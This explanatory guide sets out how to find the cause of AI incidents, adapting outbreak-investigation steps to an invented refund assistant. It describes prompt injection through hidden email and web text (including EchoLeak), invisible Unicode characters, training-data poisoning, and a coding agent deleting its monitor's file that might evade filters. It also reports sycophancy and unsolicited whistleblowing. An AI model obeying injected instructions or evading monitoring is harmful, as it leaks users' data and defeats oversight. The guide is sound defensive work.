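# Finding the cause of an AI incident: model, prompt, data or tool

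## What can fail in an AI system, and how outbreak investigators find a cause

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or helped to cause, harm. The system might be a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, or an agent (a model that acts through other software) that wipes a company's files. An event that almost causes harm is a near miss, and definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions: the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts only harm that happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes "near harm" events. Laws add narrower definitions to decide what companies must report.

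Finding the cause of an AI incident is difficult partly because an AI system is a set of connected parts, often controlled by different companies. A fault in any part can cause the same bad behaviour.

### One request and seven places where it can go wrong

An imaginary online shop has a support assistant that can issue refunds. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. Before the model processes that message, ordinary code called the scaffolding assembles the text the model will work from, known as its context. The context begins with the system prompt, which holds the shop's standing instructions on matters such as tone and refund limits. Then come the customer's message and any documents the scaffolding has looked up, such as the refund policy and the customer's old emails.

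The model then writes a continuation. This may be a tool call, a short structured request such as "refund order 1182, amount 40". The scaffolding passes the request to a tool, here the shop's payment service, and adds the result it returns to the context. The model then runs again, and this repeats until it writes the reply that the customer sees. The model runs on the serving infrastructure, which consists of processors and software. The developer trained the model long beforehand, using a large body of data to set its numerical weights.

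Now suppose the shop discovers that the assistant refunded $4,000.

| Candidate cause | How it could turn $40 into $4,000 | Where the repair goes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model slips on a decimal point, or gives way to an angry customer | Retraining, another model, or a cap on what it can do alone |
| Prompt | The system prompt asks for amounts in cents, but the payment service expects dollars | The wording of the prompt |
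| Injected text | An old email from the customer contains a hidden line ordering a refund of 4,000 | Filters on incoming text, and fewer powers for a model that reads it |
| Training data | Somebody planted training examples that pair a certain phrase with huge refunds | The data, followed by retraining |
| Tool | The payment service switched from cents to dollars last night | The payment service |
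| Scaffolding | The code drops the decimal point from "40.00" | The code |
| Serving infrastructure | A faulty processor corrupts the digits as the model produces them | The hardware |

The rows for model and training data overlap, since everything a model does depends partly on its training. The training data row covers identifiable faults in the data, or in the feedback that developers use to reward some answers over others. The model row covers abilities and dispositions that nobody can trace to such a fault.

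The refund case is invented, but several of the rows have real counterparts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how a change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025. The paper also describes security testers who got Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent to reveal sensitive user information by putting instructions in an email. This is called prompt injection, which means planting text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. In the paper's third case, an agent with remote access to its user's computer changed the system until the computer was unusable.

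People outside engineering tend to forget that hardware can be the cause. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 and noted that faulty graphics processors can make a model output gibberish. Among the severe incidents with a detailed diagnosis, they attributed 27.2% to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to code bugs, 14.1% to customers using the service wrongly and 12.7% to operators' errors. These shares can't be assumed to hold for harmful behaviour, because only 14.5% of the incidents involved bad output (the others were slow or failed services) and the scheme has no category for the model's own dispositions. The finding that does apply to harmful behaviour is that engineers could not diagnose an incident from its symptom alone, because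 the same symptom could have several root causes.

"Bad data" is too vague to identify a cause, because it can mean either training data or documents the model reads at run time. Training data shapes the model's weights, so a fault in it affects every product built on that model version until the developer retrains or replaces the model. A document read at run time affects only the sessions that load it, and deleting it ends the problem. An attack that plants material in training data is called data poisoning, and one that plants text in what the model reads while working is called prompt injection. An investigator who finds a web page used in an attack still has to work out how it reached the model, since a crawler may have collected it for training or a search tool may have fetched it during a conversation.

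### Why the cause matters

Suppose a coding agent deletes a file belonging to the software that monitors it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, works through a similar case. The model may have been confused, for instance if it was trying to speed up the program and thought the monitoring was unnecessary. Then a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. But if the model meant to escape monitoring, it will get round the filter, which only looks for particular patterns of text. There are many ways to destroy a file without typing the usual command, such as running a script that overwrites it with blanks. The company would then need stronger and more expensive protection.

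The deletion looks the same in both cases. *Model Incrimination*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, starts from this difficulty. A concerning action is not enough to establish that a model is misaligned, meaning that it acted against its developer's or user's wishes because of its own dispositions rather than by mistake. A tool may also have returned the wrong file path, or a comment in the code may have contained an injected instruction, and neither retraining the model nor monitoring it more strictly would fix those problems.

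### The steps of an outbreak investigation

Epidemiologists have long used a routine for this kind of problem, in which many sources could explain the same illness and people keep falling ill during the investigation. *Lesson 6*, a training chapter on outbreaks from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes the routine in thirteen steps.

One of the chapter's examples, an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease (a bacterial pneumonia) in Louisiana, illustrates the reasoning. The investigators found that patients did not cluster by home or workplace and had no connection with the town's cooling towers, so they compared patients with people who did not have the disease. Of 27 patients, 25 had shopped at one particular grocery store, compared with 28 of the 54 people without the disease. The investigators then asked where in the store people had gone and for how long. The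 answers pointed to a machine that sprayed mist over the fruit and vegetables, and a laboratory found the outbreak strain in the machine's water.

The thirteen steps below come from public health practice. Each has a proposed counterpart for AI, which no standards body has adopted.

1. Prepare for field work. Find out which company runs which part of the system, who can read the logs, and what has gone wrong in similar systems before.
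2. Establish the existence of an outbreak. Compare the number of reports with the usual number, remembering that press coverage or a jump in users also pushes reports up.
3. Verify the diagnosis. Read the original transcripts and tool records to confirm that the system did what the complaint describes.
4. Construct a working case definition. Write down which behaviour, on which system and in which period, makes a session a case, and leave the suspected cause out of the wording.
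5. Find cases systematically and record information. Search all the logs, since the complaints that raised the alarm may be unrepresentative, and give each case a row in a table known as a line list.
6. Perform descriptive epidemiology, meaning a description by time, place and person. Sort the cases by hour, by model version and product, and by type of user or task.
7. Develop hypotheses. Go through the seven candidate causes, and read whatever reasoning the model wrote out before it acted.
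8. Evaluate the hypotheses. Check whether cases are more frequent in sessions that had the suspect prompt, document, tool or model version than in sessions that did not.
9. Reconsider and refine. If a new release comes under suspicion, narrow it down to one component of the release, as the Louisiana team went from the store to the machine.
10. Compare with laboratory and environmental studies. Run a case again with the suspect part changed, and inspect the tools and code directly.
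11. Implement control and prevention measures. Switch off the tool or undo the latest change, then make the lasting repair once the cause is clear.
12. Initiate or maintain surveillance. Watch whether new cases stop after the repair, and whether they appear in other products that use the same model.
13. Communicate findings. Report the cause, the evidence for it and the remaining doubt.

CDC calls the order of the steps conceptual and wants control measures in place as early as possible, even before an investigation starts if a suitable measure exists. Other CDC material divides the work differently. *Conducting a Field Investigation* (King, Bensyl and colleagues, 2025) uses ten steps, and *Acute Enteric Disease Outbreaks* (Williams, Whitlock and Wise) uses seven for food-borne and other intestinal illness.

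### Where AI incidents differ from outbreaks

The biggest difference favours the AI investigator, because food-borne outbreaks leave poor evidence. Williams and colleagues explain that two to four weeks typically pass between a person falling ill and officials using DNA fingerprinting to link the illness to an outbreak, and by then the patient has forgotten the meal and the food is gone. If the outbreak ends before anyone finds the source, officials declare it unknown. Investigators also cannot repeat the meal with one dish left out to test whether that dish caused the illness.

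Investigators can often re-run an AI incident with one detail changed. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, asked Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, to improve an email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. In 65% of runs the model blew the whistle, for example by adding its concerns to the email. When the researchers replaced the surveillance content with something mundane, the rate fell to zero. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, have automated this kind of work with a pipeline that looks for unexpected model behaviour and explains it by editing prompts. However, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that reproducibility is far from guaranteed. Investigators need at least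 the full message history and snapshots of the files, and even those may not be enough if the model was using live outside services.

A second difference makes the investigator's job harder: the parts of an AI system can change overnight. A frozen sample of Salmonella is still the outbreak strain a month later, but a company may have replaced the model behind a product, or rewritten its system prompt, between the incident and the first attempt to reproduce it. The investigator can then conclude little from failing to reproduce the behaviour, because the system under test is no longer the one that failed. A change to one component can also disrupt another that nobody changed. Chen and colleagues attribute 6.4% of the severe incidents they studied to configuration updates, which included settings that had become incompatible with other parts. Software changes usually have exact dates, though,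 and a list of them is a good source of possible causes.

Epidemiologists sometimes face evidence that somebody designed. In The Dalles, Oregon, investigators traced a salmonella outbreak to the salad bars of several restaurants but could find no common ingredient or supplier. A year later, a member of a local cult admitted that the cult had contaminated the salad bars on purpose. CDC concludes that investigators should consider a deliberate act when the pattern fits no natural one. Such cases are exceptions in their work, though. The review *Methods used in microbial forensics and epidemiological investigations for stronger health systems* gives natural origin as the primary assumption of epidemiological studies and leaves the search for a culprit to a separate discipline, microbial forensics. *Converging and emerging threats to health security* reports that health agencies assume by default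 that epidemics are natural, and that the available criteria for recognising unnatural ones missed many when researchers tried them on historical events.

That default looks wrong for AI. When a system reads text that outsiders can write, investigators should consider planted text a possible cause from the first day. The attacker may also have hidden the text from people who later read the logs. Chen and colleagues mention Unicode characters that fonts cannot display but a model can still process, so a reviewer would see nothing unusual on screen. Microsoft's engineers responded with code that strips those characters from users' requests.

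### Causes combine

If the hidden line in the old email turns out to be real, the mistaken refund had three causes: the email contained the line, the model followed it, and the payment service had no upper limit. Removing any one of these would have prevented the loss. There is therefore no good way to pick one as "the" cause, and trying to may do damage if the shop deletes the email and considers the matter closed. Ezell and colleagues instead treat an incident as a chain of causes, an approach borrowed from the study of human error in fields such as aviation. In their example of a prompt injection, poor input checking and a malicious web page both contribute, and different parties can act on each. It seems more useful to ask which changes would have prevented the harm and who can make them.

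Even good experiments can miss causes that act in combination. When Aditya and Gerson removed only the ethically troubling content from the files, the whistleblowing rate fell from 65% to 35%. It fell to about 3% only when they removed several factors together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it lowered the rate once some of the stronger factors were removed. An investigator who tested one factor at a time would have ruled out the country too early. OpenAI had a similar problem after an update in April 2025 made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that changes which had each looked beneficial may have tipped the model toward flattery when combined.

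Researchers who automate the diagnosis of failures disagree about whether to look for a single faulty step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step whose error ultimately makes the system fail. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that often no such single step exists. They had three experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 logs of several AI agents working together, and the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. Some of that disagreement is about standards more than causes. For example, one expert may expect the agents to search the web first while another accepts starting with code, so they locate the error in different places. Investigators can reduce this problem by writing down early what the system should have done.

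### How far the method is established

Outbreak investigation has a track record in public health, and re-running with changes has one in AI research, but the combination of the two does not. A July 2026 review of the field by Sidhu and colleagues still lists whether and how to standardise triage of AI incidents as an open problem. By triage they mean the first sorting, which separates false alarms from genuine incidents and assigns a severity, while Chen and colleagues use the word for choosing the team that will handle the problem. Neither sense includes finding the cause, which is harder to standardise.

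Others have borrowed from epidemiology, mainly to follow trends across many incidents. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, distinguish six phases in the emergence of a type of incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) addresses the problem that counts of reported incidents can rise because of media attention or wider use of AI, as well as any real change in how often AI does harm. For a single incident, the framework of Ezell and colleagues comes closest: it provides hypotheses about the cause and lists the records an investigator would need to test each one. When they wrote it in 2025, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI already called for root cause analysis of serious incidents, but the EU had not yet described how to carry one out.

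## Containing the harm and saving the evidence

When the online shop discovers its $4,000 refund, it has to prevent another and keep the records that could explain what happened. These goals conflict because many ways of stopping an AI system change or delete evidence an investigator would want to examine.

### Stopping the harm before anyone knows the cause

CDC's advice to start control measures before the cause is known also applies to AI. A 2026 Microsoft security blog post likewise recommends stopping the ongoing harm first and investigating in parallel. Speed matters because a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees one. Under Microsoft's checklist *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, companies should be able to take at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, whatever the cause. Over the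 next 24 hours, they extend the first crude blocks to related cases, and the lasting repair may take days or weeks.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, tells responders to make forensic copies before containment. That conflicts with Microsoft's sequence if copying takes an hour and a bad refund goes out every minute. The shop can avoid most of the conflict by starting with a step that doesn't alter the records, such as having the payment service hold all refunds for approval. Copying has to come first when a containment step erases records, as resetting an assistant's memory or purging its conversation history does. CoSAI suggests both steps for assistants with a memory.

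| Action | What it costs | What evidence it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke a credential, such as the assistant's key to the payment service | Other software that shares the key stops working | The record of what the key allowed, if nobody copied it |
| Disable a tool, or hold its requests for approval | Staff do the work by hand | The tool's state at the time, such as a queue of pending refunds |
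| Restore the old prompt | The shop loses whatever the new wording fixed | The suspect wording, if the shop kept no earlier versions |
| Roll back the model | Old faults may return, and the old model may not suit the current prompt | Access to the suspect version, if the developer withdraws it |
| Shut everything down | No customer gets service | Temporary files and unfinished sessions |

Companies should decide in advance who may take these steps. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, the incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, engineers carry it out, and the legal team advises. A company that rents its model from a developer can switch only to versions the developer still offers.

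CoSAI and Microsoft also expect different things of the investigation. CoSAI wrote for security teams facing an attacker, so it asks them to eliminate the root cause and then try to reproduce the attack. Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect, and that responders shouldn't wait for certainty before acting. Microsoft's expectation seems safer for a shop that doesn't yet know whether it faces an attacker or a mix-up between dollars and cents.

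### Using containment as a test

Holding all refunds stops the losses whatever the cause, so it doesn't help the shop find the cause. Restoring yesterday's prompt does help, because it changes only one possible cause and the shop can see whether the errors stop. The shop can do both by having the payment service hold the refunds while the assistant keeps proposing them. It can then change one part at a time and check whether the proposals improve. This use of containment is a proposed adaptation, not part of CoSAI's or Microsoft's containment advice.

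Suppose the assistant handles 400 refund requests an hour and gets 12 of them wrong. The shop then restores the old prompt and changes nothing else. If the new prompt had no part in the fault, about 12 of the next 400 proposals should also be wrong, and the chance of seeing no errors is roughly 1 in 200,000. An hour without errors would therefore be strong evidence that the new prompt played a part. If the shop had also switched to an older model, it could not tell from that hour whether the prompt or the model was at fault.

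Rare faults take longer to rule out. If the assistant gets only one request in 1,000 wrong, an hour of 400 requests has a 67% chance of showing no errors even if the change did nothing. The shop would need about 3,000 requests without an error to bring that chance down to 5%. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of the repair because a single passed test can't verify a fix in a system whose output varies from run to run.

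This arithmetic holds only if the requests after two o'clock resemble those before it, and they may not if, for instance, an attacker has stopped. The shop can guard against this by giving the old prompt to a random half of new sessions and comparing the halves over the same hour. If bad proposals continue under the old prompt, that doesn't rule out the new wording. It may be one of several causes, or it may have led the assistant to save a bad note that stays in its memory after the wording is removed.

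Some harm is so urgent that the company must stop it before trying to separate the causes. If an agent is sending private files to a stranger or deleting backups, the company should revoke the keys, disable the tools and stop the agent all at once, recording the time of each action to the minute. Investigators can separate the causes later in a replay, by running the system again from a saved point. The same applies to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, because the answer itself does the harm. Unless staff can check each answer before the patient sees it, leaving half the patients on the suspect version would be indefensible.

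### Which evidence to save

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes, which they divide into three classes, because the easiest records to collect aren't always the ones needed to identify the cause.

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next: training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion: how the user defined the task, the tools, and the information the agent read. In one of their examples, a support agent gives a customer generic advice because a limit on requests has blocked it from looking up the order history.
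- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures in handling the task. An agent adding card payments to a website might overlook code that already exists (observation), fail to grasp that subscribers need repeat billing (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution).

Contextual and system factors lead to cognitive errors, which come last in the chain. Cognitive errors are flaws that an observer can see in the output, and the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. If the refund came from a hidden line in an old email, the email would be a contextual factor, a filter that missed the line would be a system factor, and treating the line as an order would be a cognitive error. A faulty processor fits none of the listed categories, which aren't claimed to be complete.

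The evidence to save comes in three groups. Activity logs should cover every component, including filters and the code that reads the model's output. Otherwise, if "4000" appears where "40.00" should, investigators can't tell whether the model wrote it or the scaffolding dropped the decimal point. System documentation includes change logs that record new training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffolding code. Tool information covers the tool's version, its errors, what it allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after the incident. Some of this evidence, such as browser settings or installed software, exists only on the user's side, so investigators have to ask for it.

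The table below condenses the one in which Ezell and colleagues link evidence to class.

| Evidence | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts, scaffolding logs | Yes | No | No |
| User prompts, outside information the model read | No | Yes | No |
| Written reasoning, responses and actions, log metadata such as timestamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documents, change logs, system artifacts such as code | Yes | No | No |
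| Configuration, access to the model and system (mainly for reconstruction) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool information | No | Yes | No |

An investigator should use the table to decide where to look first, not what to throw away. Some of the "No" entries look too strict. For example, Ezell and colleagues count a conflict between the system prompt and the user's prompt as a contextual factor, and nobody can detect that conflict without the system prompt. The row on written reasoning is most useful for telling apart causes that would produce the same action, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what drove its output.

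Microsoft also recommends, in its advice on monitoring AI systems, that logs record where each piece of the context came from. In its example, an email agent asks a research agent to look something up. The research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes the text on, and the email agent then forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. Ordinary monitoring shows no errors. Investigators can distinguish a model's error from an attack that exploited misplaced trust if they have the origin of each text, the details of each tool call and the permissions in force.

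Replay needs a more exact set of records than reading does:

- the exact versions of the model, prompt, scaffolding and tools;
- the sampling settings, chiefly the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and the seed, the number that starts the random generator;
- the full message history in the form the model received it;
- a snapshot of the file system from before the agent changed anything;
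- the recorded tool results, because the payment service now lists order 1182 as refunded and would answer the same request differently.

CoSAI adds the original raw output to this list. A model generally won't produce exactly the same output twice from the same input, so investigators can use replays to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, but not to recover a lost transcript.

### EchoLeak, and what nobody outside can answer

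EchoLeak, a 2025 Copilot flaw, let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. The user didn't have to click on anything, since Copilot had access to the inbox. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

Ezell and colleagues applied their three classes to the public record and found gaps in each. Among the system factors, Copilot's scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious text nor stopped private data from leaving. Microsoft has not published the design, so outsiders can't say which defence failed or why. The main contextual factor was an attacker's text in the inbox, but it is hard to tell from the public accounts what kinds of email would have worked. The cognitive error is the most uncertain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

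As with the coding agent that deleted a monitoring file, the right fix depends on the cause. Marking outside material more clearly might be enough if the model mistook it for legitimate instructions, but would do little if the model recognised that the commands came from outside and obeyed them anyway. To tell which happened, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and any reasoning the model wrote. They would also need documents and change logs for Copilot's defences and the patch, because outsiders can't judge how much risk remains without them.

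An investigator could establish from Copilot's standard audit log alone that Copilot had opened the malicious email, but not how the model interpreted it. According to Microsoft's documentation, a record can include the user, the time, the files and emails Copilot opened, the model version, and a flag on any item where the system detected an injection attempt. The flag would be missing if the detector had missed the attack. The record identifies messages by number and does not include their text. TechInformed, a trade news site, quotes Microsoft's June 2026 playbook for investigators as confirming that audit logs leave out the full text, which investigators must look for in separate compliance tools.

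Microsoft (2026) recommends reviewing such records in a fixed order: who used the system and when, then what the system accessed, and finally the security alerts. This order makes investigators less likely to settle on a theory too early because of an alert. The playbook treats even a jailbreak flag, which marks a suspected attempt to talk the model out of its rules, as only a possible sign of an attack.

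### How long the records last

Investigators often have less time than they expect. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes what business customers send and receive through its programming interface within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage rules and separate agreements. A shop that notices the refund on a bank statement three weeks later has about nine days left. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a 29-day retention period for requests sent in batches, while transcripts from its hosted agent service remain until the customer deletes them. The shop should list every record it needs, with its expiry date, on the first day and ask each company involved to suspend deletion.

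Some customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't store prompts or answers after responding. If the customer kept no logs either, there may be no transcript. Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting who qualifies for such contracts. Anthropic has since restricted them for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days by default, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden prompt.

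Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* therefore announced a system that can keep the records in the customer's own cloud account. Some eligible customers get zero retention until it is ready. OpenAI kept zero retention available for its frontier models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews automated checks across interactions, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes these as sending OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. OpenAI's version also requires storage that the customer controls. Investigators will increasingly have to get transcripts from the customer, since the developer may not have them.

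Customers therefore need to check their own settings before an incident. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit records for 180 days by default, but audit logging is initially off for small and medium business licences. Separate retention policies cover the text of prompts and answers, and Microsoft's *Configure Retention Policies for AI Prompts and Responses* warns that organisations may lose this text if they launch without one.

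Keeping all logs forever would create a privacy risk, since they hold customers' addresses, complaints and sometimes medical details. Ezell and colleagues propose storing complete logs for a limited period and keeping them longer if an investigation begins. For agents that handle money or log in to users' accounts, the period would be longer from the start. Incident reports could include redacted logs, with the full versions available to investigators on request.

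## Defining a case and finding every one

Once the shop has secured its records, it can find out whether the $4,000 refund was a single mishap or one of hundreds. Somebody first has to write a case definition, so that it's clear what to count. CDC's *Outbreak and Case Definitions* builds one from clinical features, person, place and time. CDC's *Lesson 1* gives an example from an outbreak of listeriosis, a bacterial infection, in North Carolina. A case was a resident of Winston-Salem who fell ill between 24 October 2000 and 4 January 2001, had an illness compatible with listeriosis, and had the bacterium isolated from a normally sterile part of the body. The definition doesn't mention the homemade cheese that investigators linked to the outbreak.

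For an AI incident, the proposed equivalent has three parts: the behaviour, the system and the period.

### Writing the definition

The shop's first draft of the case definition might well be "refunds caused by prompt injection", because an employee has already found a hidden line in the customer's old email. CDC warns that building the suspected cause into the definition is a common mistake. If investigators suspect that working in the west wing of a building made people ill, they should count illness throughout the building and then check whether the west wing had more of it, rather than define a case as illness among west-wing workers.

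Suppose the assistant has made 60 wrong refunds, 20 of them in sessions with hidden text. Under the bad definition, the shop counts only those 20, so an attack seems to explain every case. The shop deletes the emails and closes the investigation, but it keeps losing money to whatever caused the other 40. Staff also can't apply the definition without first deciding what caused each refund, which is what they are trying to find out.

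A better definition would be: *a session handled by the support assistant between 1 February and 9 March in which the payment service paid out, or held for approval, more than the refund policy allowed for that order.*

The wording of the behaviour can assign fault. "The assistant issued a refund it was not authorised to give" blames the assistant, even though it sounds neutral. If the payment service had switched from cents to dollars, the assistant would have sent the same number as before, and a strict reader might leave those refunds out. It's safer to count money that left the shop or would have left it. Refunds held for approval are only near misses, but if they were excluded, the cases would appear to stop as soon as the shop began holding refunds.

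The case definition names the system as "the support assistant" rather than "the new model version" to avoid assuming a cause. The choice of period can also assume one. If the shop changed its prompt on 8 March and counts only cases from that day on, every case will have the new prompt. Starting five weeks earlier lets staff see whether wrong refunds also happened under the old prompt.

Epidemiologists sometimes break this rule. CDC's first definition of SARS, published in March 2003 before anyone had confirmed the virus, required either contact with a suspected patient or travel to an affected area. The requirement made sense for finding people who might spread the disease, since many illnesses cause fever and a cough, but it would have made the definition useless for testing whether travel was a risk. A shop that has already confirmed a prompt injection could likewise use a narrow definition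 to watch for repeats.

### Grading the cases

Some records will be incomplete, so investigators grade each case by how sure they are that the event happened, whatever its cause.

| Grade | Evidence the shop requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The payment record shows an amount above the policy limit, and staff have checked that nobody approved an exception | $4,000 for a $40 kettle |
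| Probable | The payment record shows an amount above the limit, but the approval record is missing | $900 for a $90 lamp, with no record of who could have approved it |
| Suspected | A complaint or odd log entry that nobody has yet matched to a payment | A customer writes that her refund looks far too big |

Not every case has to be confirmed. CDC explains that when diarrhoea breaks out on a cruise ship, investigators usually test a few patients and presume that the others with matching symptoms have the same infection. If the shop finds 500 refunds that are each exactly 100 times too large, it could check 20 by hand and leave the rest as probable.

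A stricter case definition usually misses more real errors but includes fewer false ones. Suppose the assistant handled 10,000 refund requests and got 300 wrong. A loose definition that includes suspected cases might catch 285 of the 300 errors, but also include 485 of the 9,700 requests it handled correctly, so only 37% of the listed cases would be real errors. A tight definition limited to confirmed cases might catch only 180 errors and include 10 correctly handled requests, so 95% of the listed cases would be real errors.

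CDC generally advises starting with a loose definition, while the investigator is still learning how far the problem extends, and tightening it before testing a suspected cause, because false cases dilute the evidence. If a certain document was present in 80% of the real cases and 10% of ordinary sessions, it would appear in about 76% of the cases on the tight list but only 36% of those on the loose one.

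A tight definition can also mislead if the cases it leaves out differ from the ones it keeps. Suppose the shop confirms a case only when it has the full transcript, and transcripts expire after 30 days. Every confirmed case will then be recent, so the fault will seem to have started last month.

Definitions can change as investigators learn more. In 1989, health officials first defined a new illness, eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, by a high count of one type of white blood cell. They later halved the required count but also required severe muscle pain. If investigators of an AI incident change their definition in this way, they also have to regrade the old sessions, or the number of cases will jump on the day of the change.

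### Telling a real rise from more reports or more use

An increase in complaints can come from three sources, which multiply together:

*reports = number of uses × harm per use × share of harm that people report*

Suppose complaints about wrong refunds rise from 60 one week to 180 the next, even though the assistant's error rate hasn't changed. In the second week, the shop held a sale that doubled refund requests from 20,000 to 40,000, and it added a button for reporting mistakes. Staff apply the same case definition to the payment records of both weeks and find 600 wrong refunds in the first and 1,200 in the second, which is 3% of requests each week. Complaints tripled because requests doubled and the share of errors that customers reported rose from 10% to 15%.

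The shop's problem is still serious, but it is older than the complaints suggested, and the cause is unlikely to be anything that changed over the weekend. Investigators therefore need a baseline (the usual rate) and a denominator (the number of times the harm could have happened). Here the right denominator is refund requests. If the shop divided by all conversations, a surge in questions about late deliveries would make the assistant look safer.

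An investigator doesn't have to prove that cases have increased before starting work. CDC notes that health agencies sometimes respond to a single case if it is severe enough, and a $4,000 refund for a kettle is probably severe enough to investigate.

### Why press reports can't give a true rate

The shop can count its own refund requests, but researchers who study AI incidents worldwide usually have only press reports and rough guesses about use. Two groups have borrowed methods from epidemiology to work with this limited data.

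*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* starts with a question of the form "Among [subjects] that [had an opportunity for harm], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" It then estimates harm and opportunity separately. In its main example, US users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in an estimated 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Total harm therefore grew about 1.7-fold, while the rate per conversation fell from 60% to 33%.

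I would not rely on the fall in the estimated rate, because the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's figures on how often its own models responded badly in difficult conversations, which the framework applies to every company's chatbot. The comparison with press data is more robust. The AI Incident Database contained two matching incidents for 2024, against an estimate of 2.4 million. In the framework, the database therefore gives only a lower bound on harm.

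Abraham and colleagues go further in correcting the counts. They first adjust for reporting delay. If only 40% of incidents normally reach the database within a month, for instance, then 10 reports from last month suggest that about 25 incidents happened. Next they adjust for use with an exposure offset, which in its simplest form looks like this:

*log(expected incidents) = log(miles driven) + a + b × month*

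The miles term has no coefficient to estimate, so doubling the miles doubles the expected number of incidents, and *b* measures how the rate per mile changes over time. The last adjustment, for media attention, uses data on Google searches. Nobody records how often deepfake tools are used, so the researchers substituted the number of "stars" that programmers had given eight popular tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars are a weak substitute because they measure programmers' interest rather than the number of fakes.

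Researchers can check press-based counts of self-driving car incidents against official records, because California requires companies testing the cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues found almost no correlation between the monthly counts from the two sources (0.12, where 1 would be perfect). The press-based database had no incidents in 54% of the months they compared, while the regulator recorded at least one collision every month. Press-based reports arrived 170 days late on average, but shifting the counts by up to six months didn't produce a significant match. Some of the mismatch may arise because the database also covers incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas with a human supervising.

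The mandatory data also show what a denominator can add. The number of incidents stayed flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall, though that decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

Correcting for delay or mileage cannot recover incidents that no journalist wrote about. The share that journalists cover is unknown and changes with the news. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by recording routine use along with failures. Every time a professional such as a doctor or lender consults an AI system, software would fill in eight standard fields, including the request, the recommendation, the reasons given and whether the professional overrode the recommendation. These records would automatically supply the denominator for a failure rate. The system is still a concept and relies on another language model to score the answers.

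### Looking beyond the complaints

A company that looks for cases only in its monitoring system will miss many of them. Chen and colleagues found that people, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. This was partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were also adapted from ones built for other kinds of software, and users were often the first to notice that a model's output was wrong.

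One monitor in the study raised an alarm when more than 4% of requests failed within an hour. It would have missed the shop's wrong refunds, because the payments still go through and don't count as failed requests. Even if they did count, the assistant gets only 3% of refunds wrong, which is below the threshold.

Making monitors more sensitive also makes them raise more false alarms. At Microsoft, 11.0% of the AI incidents raised by monitors were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those raised by people. Sidhu and colleagues expect that balancing sensitivity against the work of checking alerts will get harder as AI systems grow.

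CDC warns that the cases that first raise concern are often few and unrepresentative. The shop's complaints are an extreme example, because customers who receive too little will complain, but many who receive $4,000 for a kettle won't. If staff relied on complaints, they might conclude that the assistant was paying too little.

So the shop has to search its payment records for every refund above the policy limit, whether or not anyone complained. It should also ask the payment company and the model's developer whether other customers have had the same problem, much as health officials telephone hospitals. Other teams can have incidents recorded under a different name. Chen and colleagues looked for these by searching incident ticket titles for words such as "GPT" and "LLM".

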